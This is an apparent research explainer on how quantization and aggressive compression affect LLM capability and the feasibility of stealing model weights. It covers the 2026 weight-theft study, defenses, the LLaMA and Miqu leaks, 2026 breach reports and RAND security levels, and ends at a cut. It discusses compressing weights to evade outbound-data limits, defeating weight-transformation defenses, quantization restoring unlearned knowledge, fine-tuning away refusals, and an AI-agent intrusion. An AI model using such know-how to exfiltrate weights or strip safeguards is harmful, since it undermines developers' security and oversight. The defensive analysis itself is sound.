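The 3-bit GSQ-RCO copy solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original but scored 96.9 percent on AIME, compared with the original's 97.7, so a math test alone would not have shown most of the damage. The mixed 2-bit copy of R1 may also have lost ability that its tests didn't show, because Zhao and colleagues tested it only on questions and short programs.

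NariQ, Kim's own method, did much better at the same sizes. Most methods calibrate on web pages and weight every token equally. NariQ calibrates on sessions in which the original model worked as an agent, and it measures error only on the tokens the model wrote, not on the tool outputs it read. It then gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding does the most harm. The 2.5-bit file is 8.4 GB. The original is 55.6 GB, but that includes image processing and another component that the smaller file omits.

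Kim tested only one model and made one attempt per DeepSWE task, so the copy's 47 solved tasks, compared with the original's 44, don't show that it improved. He also used different agent software from Unsloth, so the two sets of rows can be compared only roughly, but the gap at 3 bits is large. If the result holds for other models, a copy well below 4 bits could keep nearly all of a model's ability, provided its maker can run the original to generate the calibration sessions.

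### Why some copies lose more

Kim found that the squared rounding error of his number format roughly quadruples with each bit removed, so going from 4 bits to 3 or from 3 to 2 adds much more error than going from 8 to 7. How much ability is lost from a given error depends on the model and the task.

Larger models usually keep more of their ability when quantized. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests of the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs, 4-bit copies kept 93.5 percent of the original's average score at 1.5 billion parameters, 98.3 percent at 7 billion and 99.5 percent at 32 billion. Liu and colleagues found that parameter count mattered more than precision. A 3-bit copy of a 32-billion-parameter model did far better on LiveCodeBench than a 16-bit 7-billion-parameter model that takes up about as much space.

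Quantization lowers scores more on harder tasks. When Liu and colleagues rounded the weights, activations and stored context of the 32-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, its score fell by 4.2 points on AIME problems, by 1.4 on a mixed set of math problems and not at all on school math. Jang and colleagues suggest this may be because rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost equally likely, which probably happens less often on easy questions.

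Long outputs contain more points where the top tokens are almost equally likely, and a wrong token can affect everything after it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52 percent of failures, the quantized model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Words such as "Wait" and "But" often start a new line of reasoning, and quantization changed their probabilities more than those of most other words. Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit copies wrote answers of about the usual length, but 3-bit copies tended to write longer ones.

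The type of training may matter as well. When quantized to 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME problems, while the similar-sized model trained on R1's outputs lost 10. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is relevant to frontier models because they rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

The evidence is mixed on whether quantization affects some languages more than others. Under the standard 2-bit method, V3-0324 lost 3.5 points on MMLU (an English test of general knowledge), 4.6 on its Chinese counterpart, and 16 on another Chinese exam. The original V3 showed no such large difference. Kim found that storing rarely used tokens at 1 bit worsened output on multilingual text. With at least 2 bits for every token, the 2.5-bit copy scored 91.8 percent on math problems in several languages, compared with 94.0 percent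 for the original.

### Training tokens per parameter

Models that have trained on more text for their size are harder to quantize. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives a formula for the increase in a model's prediction error after post-training quantization:

added error = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters and P is the number of bits per weight after quantization. C, a, b and c are constants fitted to experiments. The added error rises with more training data and falls with more parameters. Each bit removed multiplies the added error by the same factor.

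The paper's explanation is that longer training packs more information into the weights, so disturbing them does more harm. Eventually, further training can make the quantized model worse while the 16-bit original improves. Compact copies of a fairly small model trained on a very large amount of text should therefore lose more ability.

The formula can't be used to determine how small a useful copy of a frontier model could be, because it is based on training runs far smaller than a frontier developer's and predicts error rather than performance on tasks. Later results test it only indirectly. The 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B kept 96.1 percent of its score on the harder academic tests and the 405B kept 98.9 percent, which fits the predicted effect of size but does not test the effect of extra training. The Qwen3.8-27B results show how much the quantization method matters, because the training was identical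 in every case. At 3 bits, one copy solved 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, while another roughly matched it. A better method can apparently overcome much of the sensitivity to quantization that comes from long training.

### Quantization can restore unlearned knowledge

A compact copy can also have abilities that the original seems to lack. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text or dangerous instructions. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that 4-bit quantization tends to restore the "forgotten" knowledge, while 8-bit copies behave much like the unlearned original.

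This can happen when unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31. With the 4-bit scale of 0.1 from the earlier rounding example, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. An 8-bit scale for the same group has steps of about 0.0055, small enough to keep the two values distinct.

A safety test of the 16-bit model therefore doesn't cover its 4-bit copy. A developer that relies on unlearning should test every quantized version it serves. It should also assume that a thief who quantizes the stolen weights might recover what the unlearning seemed to remove.

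### What this implies for closed models

Only their developers can run these tests on closed frontier models, so estimates have to come from open models. The best open models are close enough in ability for the comparison to be useful. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot AI ranked its Kimi K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3's official weights are at 4 bits, so a 4-bit model can have nearly frontier ability. However, Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights, and a closed model trained without them might lose more ability when quantized.

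On this evidence, a defender should expect an 8-bit copy of a closed model to be practically as good as the original, and a 4-bit copy to keep nearly all of its ability on most tasks. A good 3-bit copy is plausible, though the strongest evidence on long agent tasks comes from a single 27-billion-parameter model. A 2-bit copy would probably be noticeably weaker but still useful. Some closed models may lose more ability when quantized because they were trained for longer or with more reinforcement learning, but their developers mostly don't publish enough detail to tell.

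A quantized copy is worth stealing if it is better than what the thief can download for free, even if it is worse than the original. The 1-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 still matched the model's uncompressed predecessor. The developer of a closed model can measure this risk by quantizing its own model and comparing the copies with the best open models. The comparison should include long agent tasks, because short tests can make a badly damaged copy look almost perfect.

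## Compression below two bits and the 2026 weight-theft study

The standard forms of GPTQ and AWQ fail when they store every weight at two bits. In tests from *QUASAR* (2026), a model fine-tuned for math scored 83.8 percent on MATH-500, but only 2.1 percent after 2-bit GPTQ and 1.5 percent after 2-bit AWQ. Other methods compress further by encoding weights in groups, and some now produce working models at about one bit per weight. Brown, Rivera and colleagues argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief could compress further still, because the thief can repair a damaged copy after stealing it.

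### Storing weights in groups

Vector quantization replaces a whole group of weights at once. The software keeps a list of typical groups, called a codebook, and stores only the number of the entry closest to each group. This codebook has four entries, each for a pair of weights:

| Code | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.4, 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1, −0.1 |

The weights from the earlier rounding example form the pairs (0.12, −0.70) and (0.33, 0.07). The closest codebook entries are 0 and 1, which decode to (0.1, −0.6) and (0.3, 0.1). Each two-bit code covers two weights, so the average is one bit per weight. These entries were chosen to fit the example. A real codebook needs many more, but it adds little to the file size because so many groups of weights share it.

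Larger groups can bring the average below one bit. A codebook of 256 entries for groups of 16 weights uses 8 bits per group, or half a bit per weight. Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShamAN-Q* that rounding each weight separately can't go below one bit, because every weight then needs at least one.

Grouping numbers also reduces the error at a given size. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of storing random numbers from a bell-curve distribution at two bits each. Rounding each number separately left, at best, a squared error equal to 11.8 percent of the numbers' variance. A codebook for groups of eight left 8.9 percent, and a method that handles 256 numbers together left 6.9 percent. The theoretical minimum is 6.3 percent.

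### Why running a model limits its compression

The number of codebook entries grows exponentially with the size of the group:

entries = 2^(bits per weight × weights per group)

At two bits per weight, a codebook for groups of eight weights needs 65,536 entries, and one for groups of 16 needs more than four billion. The server has to look up the weights again for every token it generates, so the codebook should fit in the GPU's fastest memory, which is very small.

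AQLM, which Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization*, learns its codebooks from the model and can represent each group of weights as a sum of entries from several codebooks. *QuIP#* (2024) first rotates the weights so that they are roughly normally distributed, then rounds them eight at a time to a fixed grid. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), this grid comes from the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Its symmetry makes the codebook 256 times smaller, which is just small enough for the fastest memory. AQLM's 1 MiB codebook is too large to fit there. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the hardware effectively limits both methods to groups of eight weights.

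QTIP avoids this limit by calculating most of each value instead of looking it up. It stores the weights as one string of bits and decodes each weight from a 16-bit window. At two bits per weight, the window moves two bits for each new weight, so neighboring weights share 14 bits. Decoding takes at most four GPU instructions per weight. The software can still choose the codes for 256 weights together.

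*CurveTQ* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a 2-bit model after quantization improves it more than switching between any two codes, and that AQLM, QuIP# and QTIP all report their best results after fine-tuning. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) combined retraining with ordinary integer codes to reduce Qwen3-14B from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, about two bits per parameter. The compressed model scored 94.8 percent on MATH-500, compared with 97.5 percent for the original. But if a model has to run in its compact format, retraining can change it only in ways the format allows.

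### Working copies at one bit and below

Some formats use one bit per parameter or less, and models stored in them can still run directly. *QMoE* (2023) compressed a trillion-parameter SwitchTransformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, almost 20-fold, to less than one bit per parameter. That result may not carry over to current models, which are trained on much more text per parameter.

*NanoQuant* (Chong, Kim and colleagues) replaces each weight matrix with the product of two narrower matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, plus a scale for each row and column. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix becomes two 8,192 × 4,080 matrices, which take up exactly one bit per original weight, including the 16-bit scales. Using 2,032 columns instead reduces this to half a bit. The researchers compressed a 70-billion-parameter model to 5.75 GB in 13 hours on one H100. They caution that the small calibration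 set may hurt performance on other kinds of text and that reasoning may need more data.

*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the lower limit for weight quantization is 1.58 bits, enough for three values per weight. This probably doesn't rule out methods like NanoQuant, whose decoded weights can take many values even though each stored number can take only two. The theory also doesn't predict any particular model's test scores.

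However, the measured losses are large. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for a similar method, *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and its successor, *LittleBit-2* (Lee and Kim). Both methods train the compact model to imitate the original.

| Model and method | Original | 1 bit | 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LittleBit | 6.10 | 16.30 | 26.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, LittleBit-2 | 6.10 | 11.53 | 23.74 |
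| QwQ-32B, LittleBit | 6.34 | 12.08 | 35.26 |

At 0.1 bits, the Llama copies predict text only slightly better than the uncompressed 125-million-parameter OPT, which scored 27.65, although Llama and OPT split text into tokens differently. Lee and Kim also report that Gemma 3 27B averaged 47 percent on multiple-choice tests at 0.1 bits. Random guessing would average about 35 percent on the five tests they used for Llama.

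### Repairing the copy after the theft

Brown and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania, Georgia Tech and the Center for AI Safety, start from the fact that a thief has to decode a model's weights only once, while a server decodes them constantly. The thief can also retrain the decoded weights at full precision and doesn't have to return them to the compact format.

To test this, the researchers compressed two small open models with a form of vector quantization, expanded the compressed weights, and retrained the models on public text and instruction data. Retraining used 1 billion tokens for Qwen2-1.5B, about 0.01 percent as many as its original training, and 50 million for Qwen2-7B. They compared the retrained models with AQLM on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25 percent.

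| Model | Bits per parameter | Compressed, then retrained | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

(The paper labels its smallest copies "low compression", but its text confirms the order shown here.)

The 1.5-billion-parameter model at 1.15 bits is the best evidence for the premise. At that size, the AQLM copy scored no better than guessing, while the retrained copy lost only 1.6 points. As a control, Brown and colleagues applied the same retraining to randomly initialized weights, which then scored 25.6. The compressed weights must therefore have kept most of the knowledge. But the control can't show how much the retraining helped, because a damaged model may learn from a billion tokens much faster than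 a random one. Retraining the uncompressed original in the same way would have been a fairer comparison.

The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it lost 22 points, nearly half of its advantage over guessing. That 1.4 GB copy (approximate size) scored lower than the smaller model's 1.15-bit copy, which takes up about 0.2 GB. This is possibly because the 7B model got roughly 90 times less retraining per parameter. It may also be harder to compress. A run with a billion tokens would have helped separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

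### Does the evidence support 16 to 100 times?

Brown and colleagues say that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Their best result, at 1.15 bits, is about 14 times smaller than the 16-bit original, slightly below that range. The next smaller copy, at 0.58 bits, is 28 times smaller than the original and lost 8 points.

Even at 1.15 bits, the model lost more quality than its MMLU score indicates. Its prediction error on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, an increase of about 50 percent in perplexity. Sukthanker and Cameron show why a multiple-choice test might miss such damage. When they left out steps of their method on a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B, its average on seven standard tasks stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but its MATH-500 score fell from 43.0 to as low as 28.4. Brown and colleagues did not test hard reasoning or agent tasks, or any model near the frontier.

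The case for 100 times or more depends on Llama 3 70B, which they suggest might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold. They measured only the squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and say they lacked the resources for full evaluations of the Llama 3 models. Squared error on its own is hard to interpret, because it is automatically lower for a model whose weights are smaller numbers. For bell-curve random numbers, the lowest possible error is

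minimum error = variance × 2^(−2 × bits per weight)

At two bits this gives the 6.3 percent above. At 0.1 bits it gives 87 percent, barely better than replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some structure that a good method can exploit, but a claim of almost no loss at 0.1 bits would need a test of what the compressed model can still do. LittleBit's results at that size suggest the loss would be severe. QwQ-32B also lost more than the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which doesn't fit the study's suggestion that larger models compress more easily.

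The study's own smaller experiments also gave mixed results. According to the text, performance drops sharply around 0.1 bits, but a caption puts the drop at 0.5 to 0.6 bits for a 70-million-parameter model and describes the trend as less clear for larger models.

An earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed compression of only up to 16 times. Nobody appears to have replicated either version or published a direct reply. Promptfoo's *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, an entry in a catalog of AI attacks, says that independent reproduction "is not documented". Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues cite the study in a footnote in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* but base their estimates on a 1 TB model.

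A thief who can retrain the model could therefore plausibly compress it about eightfold, to two bits per weight, and ThinkBit supports this with a harder test than MMLU. The evidence for fourteenfold compression comes from one very small model, and none of the evidence for hundredfold compression involves a model's abilities. All of these methods discard information. Compression that preserves every weight exactly saves much less. Cloudflare's *Unweight*, for example, makes Llama 3.1 8B only 15 to 22 percent smaller.

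The expanded copy is as large as the 16-bit original, and repairing it by retraining all of its weights takes far more GPU memory than running it. Retraining a trillion-parameter model takes a training cluster rather than a single server, and few thieves would have such a cluster. Retraining on public text also might not restore skills that the developer built with private data and reinforcement learning.

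### What a smaller copy does to the chance of detection

Brown and colleagues estimate that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. Their calculation assumes a 1.8-trillion-parameter model compressed 32-fold, to half a bit per parameter, which is lower than for any copy they tested on MMLU. It also assumes that the defender has a fixed 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day.

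The next table shows the same kind of calculation for the one-trillion-parameter model from the first section, over a 1 Mbit/s connection. The last three columns give the chance that the defender notices the transfer before it ends, for three daily detection rates.

| Copy | Size | Time | 0.1% a day | 1% a day | 10% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 2 TB | 185 days | 17% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
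| 4-bit copy | 516 GB | 48 days | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| 1.15-bit copy | 144 GB | 13 days | 1% | 13% | 75% |

At a detection rate of 0.1 percent, the defender will probably miss even the full-size transfer, so compression changes the outcome very little. Compression matters much more at 1 percent. Raising the rate from 1 to 10 percent more than offsets compression to 4 bits and nearly offsets compression to 1.15 bits.

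The headline figures compare the 1.15-bit copy with the 16-bit original. A defender who already plans for 4-bit weights should also compare the 1.15-bit copy with the 4-bit one, which is only 3.6 times larger.

The calculation leaves out some factors that would help a defender. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more activity by an intruder might raise the detection rate, and that compressing the weights on the company's own servers takes computing power and storage that monitoring could detect.

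The company's products can matter more than compression. By the study's estimates, a typical user of a text-only service receives about 30 KB a day, while one who also gets images, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video receives more than 1 GB. A limit on outgoing data must therefore be far looser if it allows for video. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the systems that send the combined output to users, so that the limit around the weights needs to cover only the language model's own output.

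### Making weights harder to compress or piece together

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to protect the weights themselves. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, because less correlated rows look more like random numbers, which are harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, and the results were noisy. If the gain meant a 10 percent larger file, the 13-day transfer in the table would take a little over a day longer. The researchers measured the gain in squared error, so they don't know whether it would survive retraining by a thief.

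The second defense, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. Parts of a model depend only on the product of two matrices, so a server can transform one and apply the inverse transformation to the other, in the same way that 2 × 3 and 10 × 0.6 both give 6. Someone who collects pieces of the model over several weeks would hold parts of different versions that don't fit together.

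However, an attacker who knows about the scheme can convert the pieces to a common form. In a test on one layer, Brown and colleagues recovered useful weights after a few dozen training steps. Converting the whole model at once was much harder, so the defense might still hinder an attacker somewhat, but they conclude that it isn't sufficient alone. They also tried adding noise to the weights. This increased the conversion error by nearly 50 percent and lowered the MMLU score by 6 percent, but a capable attacker could filter the noise out.

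### Watermarking the weights

A watermark can show where a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't prevent theft. Brown and colleagues consider it the most promising of the three defenses because it takes few resources and is fairly robust. They hide a 128-bit message in one layer of the model that records when and where the company made that copy. If each data center's copy carries a different message, investigators can trace a leaked file to its source.

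The software makes a small change to each weight in a randomly chosen set. It spreads every bit of the message over the whole set, using a secret pattern of +1s and −1s for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the chosen weights by that bit's pattern and sums the results. The original values mostly cancel out, while the small changes add up. The software also adjusts the changes to affect the model's predictions as little as possible. Marking a layer takes 0.1 seconds on an A100.

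In the paper's test, the owner could still read the full message after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, and fewer than 3 percent of the stored bits were wrong before error correction. The error-correcting code named in the paper can normally fix only 7 wrong bits in 511, or 1.4 percent, so the actual error rate must have been well below 3 percent.

The test was much milder than the theft the study describes, in which the thief compresses the weights to around one bit and retrains them on about 800 times as many tokens. Brown and colleagues did not report whether the watermark survives this treatment, and they say they did not test deliberate removal. They watermarked only one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly.

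Even ordinary 4-bit quantization could be a problem for the watermark, because rounding can erase small changes to weights, as it does with some unlearning. The watermark has a better chance of surviving than unlearning does because each bit of its message is spread over many weights, but a developer that serves 4-bit copies would need to test the watermark on them. The owner also needs the weights to read the message, so a watermark is useful only if the stolen file turns up.

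## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The theft that Brown and colleagues modeled is hypothetical, but model weights have leaked publicly. The two best-known cases are Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023, and a Mistral model known as Miqu, in January 2024. LLaMA leaked at 16 bits, and volunteers made 4-bit copies within days. Miqu appeared only in quantized form, and volunteers converted it back to 16 bits.

### LLaMA spreads beyond approved researchers

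Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that Meta published the code and training details but required researchers and officials to apply for the weights. The weights became public on March 3, after a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, which lets people download files from one another. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first public one of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

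Whoever made the torrent had accidentally left a personal download link from Meta inside it. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, found the link while waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. The link delivered the files from Meta's servers at 220 MB per second, and he was using the model within about half an hour. He told other people, and Meta disabled the link within two hours. That did not remove the copies already downloaded, and some 90 minutes later Presser had put a complete one on a commercial storage service.

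The four LLaMA models together take roughly 220 GB at 16 bits and 70 GB at 4 bits. At 220 MB per second, transferring them takes 17 minutes at 16 bits and 5 minutes at 4 bits, so the leaker had little reason to quantize them first. 4-bit files would have saved someone on the slow torrent more than ten hours.

### Four-bit copies on ordinary computers

At first, few people could run the files. Meta's code was written for NVIDIA GPUs, and a powerful enough one cost at least $1,599, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026). gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who loaded the smallest model on March 4 with about 22 GB of GPU memory. Many who got the model running thought its output was poor. Presser traced this to the default settings for choosing each token, and found the model far better after he changed them.

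On March 10, a week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that runs LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor. In his first description of the project, *llama.cpp* (2023), Gerganov wrote that the main goal was to run the model "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook" and that he had written the software in an evening. This was possible because the 4-bit weights fit in an ordinary computer's memory, and generating text for one user depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

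The sizes below come from a copy of llama.cpp's documentation in Debian's archive. The reports of people running the models come from Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). The entry for the 30B model is an estimate by the programmer Justine Tunney (2023), who wrote that a PC with 32 GB of memory should run it comfortably.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | Where the 4-bit copy ran |
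|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13 GB | 3.9 GB | Laptop (March 10), Raspberry Pi (March 12), Pixel 6 phone (March 13) |
| 13B | 24 GB | 7.8 GB | Laptop (March 11) |
| 30B | 60 GB | 19.5 GB | PC with 32 GB of memory (estimate, April 5) |
| 65B | 120 GB | 38.5 GB | – |

The files shrank by a little more than a factor of three, to an average of about 5 bits per weight, including the scales.

The Raspberry Pi and the phone were far too slow for practical use. The Pi, a cheap single-board computer, took about 10 seconds per token and the phone took 26, so a 100-token answer would have taken about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone. The laptop results were more important. LLaMA's developers had reported that the 13B model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and Willison had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a model of that class on his own hardware.

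Quantization therefore played no part in the leak, but it let many more people use the leaked models. The effect was greater for the larger models. A laptop with 16 GB of memory could barely hold the 7B model at 16 bits, whereas quantization shrank the 65B model from 120 GB, more than any single NVIDIA GPU of the time could hold, to less than 40 GB.

Gerganov needed a week to write llama.cpp in 2023. By March 2026, it supported 17 types of hardware, and its founding team had joined Hugging Face. Because the software already exists, if another model leaked now, people could probably make and run compact copies of it almost at once, provided its architecture resembled one that llama.cpp already handles.

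### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The policy researcher Chris Meserole told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

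The company also tried to limit distribution through copyright claims. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove the repository that held Presser's download script. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of the first. By then llama.cpp was ten days old, and the notice could not remove files that people had already downloaded.

In a letter dated June 6, 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticized the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through an API (a connection to Meta's servers) instead of sending out the weights. VentureBeat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science.

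On July 18, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download. It is unclear how much the leak influenced that decision. Meta was moving toward open release, so its fairly relaxed response to the leak is a poor guide to what a company would do if its business depended on keeping the weights private.

### Miqu appears in quantized form

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. An anonymous 4chan user linked to them the same day. VentureBeat reports that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and that people wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

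A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2. It had finished the main training about four months before the leak, on the day in September 2023 when it released its first model, Mistral 7B.

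News reports described the files as quantized but did not give their sizes or exact formats. Mintlify's documentation for llama.cpp lists Llama 3.1 70B, which has about the same number of parameters, at 43 GB in a common 4-bit format and 26 GB in a 2-bit one. At 16 bits it would take up about 140 GB.

Miqu, a compressed copy of a model that Mistral called old, could apparently compete with the company's best model. Willison wrote in December 2023 that Mistral had published the weights of its first model and of Mixtral 8x7B, but kept its best one, Mistral Medium, closed. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, users found Miqu equal to or better than Mixtral in most of their tests and better than Mistral Medium in some. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 beat it. These were quick, informal tests, so the exact ranking means little.

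As far as the reports show, Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to take the files down. Mensch left a comment on the page saying that the poster "might consider attribution". He did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it had helped Mistral find the source. A watermark like the one described in the previous section could in principle identify the source if each customer's copy carried a different message.

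Mensch also did not make clear who quantized the model. If Mistral did, it gave a customer a file small enough for one employee to copy and run easily. If the customer received 16-bit weights, anyone there with access could have made the compact version using free software. Either way, Mistral lost control of the model when it handed over the weights. Limiting who may make compact copies inside a developer's own systems would not prevent this, so the developer also needs rules for the third parties that receive its models.

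### Converting the files back to 16 bits

Other users soon published a 16-bit version of Miqu. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, called it "a good unquantized version" in a post that VentureBeat quotes. "Dequantized" would be more accurate, because the conversion restores the number format but not the precision that quantization removed.

In the first rounding example, the weights 0.12 and 0.07 both come back as 0.10, which BF16 stores as 0.1001. The file returns to its original size, but the two weights are still identical.

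The 16-bit format is still useful because it can store small changes. Suppose further training would raise one of these weights by 0.001. With 4-bit values 0.1 apart, rounding would erase that change. BF16 values near 0.1 are only about 0.0005 apart, so a 16-bit file can keep it. Over many training steps, the two weights can move apart again, but toward values that suit the new training data, which are not necessarily their old ones.

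People fine-tuned the converted Miqu. The model card for one such version, Senku, reports a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions in dialogue. Senku's creator also released the changes separately, so that people who already had Miqu could download less. The score shows that the converted copy was a workable base for further training, but outsiders couldn't tell how much ability had been lost in quantization because the 16-bit original wasn't public.

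Fine-tuning doesn't strictly require conversion either. QLoRA keeps the 4-bit weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights alongside them. A developer should therefore assume that anyone with a compact copy can adapt it to new tasks or train away its refusals. An outbound cap can't prevent this, because the fine-tuning happens after the transfer.

### Differences from a theft at the frontier

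Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved applicants over a fast connection, and an employee of a Mistral customer leaked Miqu. Neither leak began with a break-in, so the two cases provide no evidence on whether a company would notice an intruder copying its weights, or on how well a cap on outbound data works.

Both models were also small by current standards. At 1 Mbit/s, a 43 GB file would take four days to transfer, while the 4-bit copy of a one-trillion-parameter model would take 48 days. The larger copy would not spread to laptops as LLaMA did, because its weights alone need seven 80 GB GPUs, but it could still spread among people who own or rent a server with that capacity.

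Neither model was the most capable of its time. LLaMA's largest version rivaled the best models with published results, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that LLaMA leaked, and GPT-4 was still ahead when Miqu appeared. The leading model would probably attract more capable thieves, and its developer would probably respond much more strongly to a leak.

### Incidents up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of the complete weights of a proprietary frontier model. Several incidents in 2026 came close in some way.

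In April, a group gained unauthorized use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had limited to about 40 organizations. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. As with Miqu, the weak point was apparently a third party. But the reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, and a company can cut off such use once it is discovered.

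Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July by an autonomous system of AI agents. The agents accessed internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

The closest case is the breach of Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers used stolen internal credentials in early October, then reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider on October 24. On November 9, Fireworks disclosed that the attackers had also accessed some customers' datasets and model weights. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, calls the weights incomplete,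 while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls them unfinished. "Incomplete" suggests parts of a file, while "unfinished" suggests a model still in training. Neither report identifies the models or says whether the attackers could run them.

杨 describes the attackers as a criminal group that wanted access tokens it could use to resell other people's AI services, so stealing weights was probably not their main aim. Even so, they reached private weights through a supplier's supplier, and customers learned of it more than two weeks after Fireworks had detected the second intrusion. The public record can lag behind events by at least that long, and it omits any theft that the victim never noticed or chose not to disclose.

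## RAND's rule that output limits should assume four-bit weights

A developer can't count on noticing every theft, but it can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report from May 2024, explains how to set such a limit and advises developers to allow for quantization when they do. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It offers the results as advice, not as a certification standard for companies.

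### The five security levels

RAND's report defines five levels of protection by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
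| SL4 | Leading state hackers and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 is the first level meant to stop a company's own employees. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Other groups have since adopted the scale, including Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

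*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, the middle of the scale. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic's risk report from August described state attackers with novel methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Each level covers dozens of measures, so we can't tell from these ratings how either company limits its output.

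### Three ways to work with the weights at SL3

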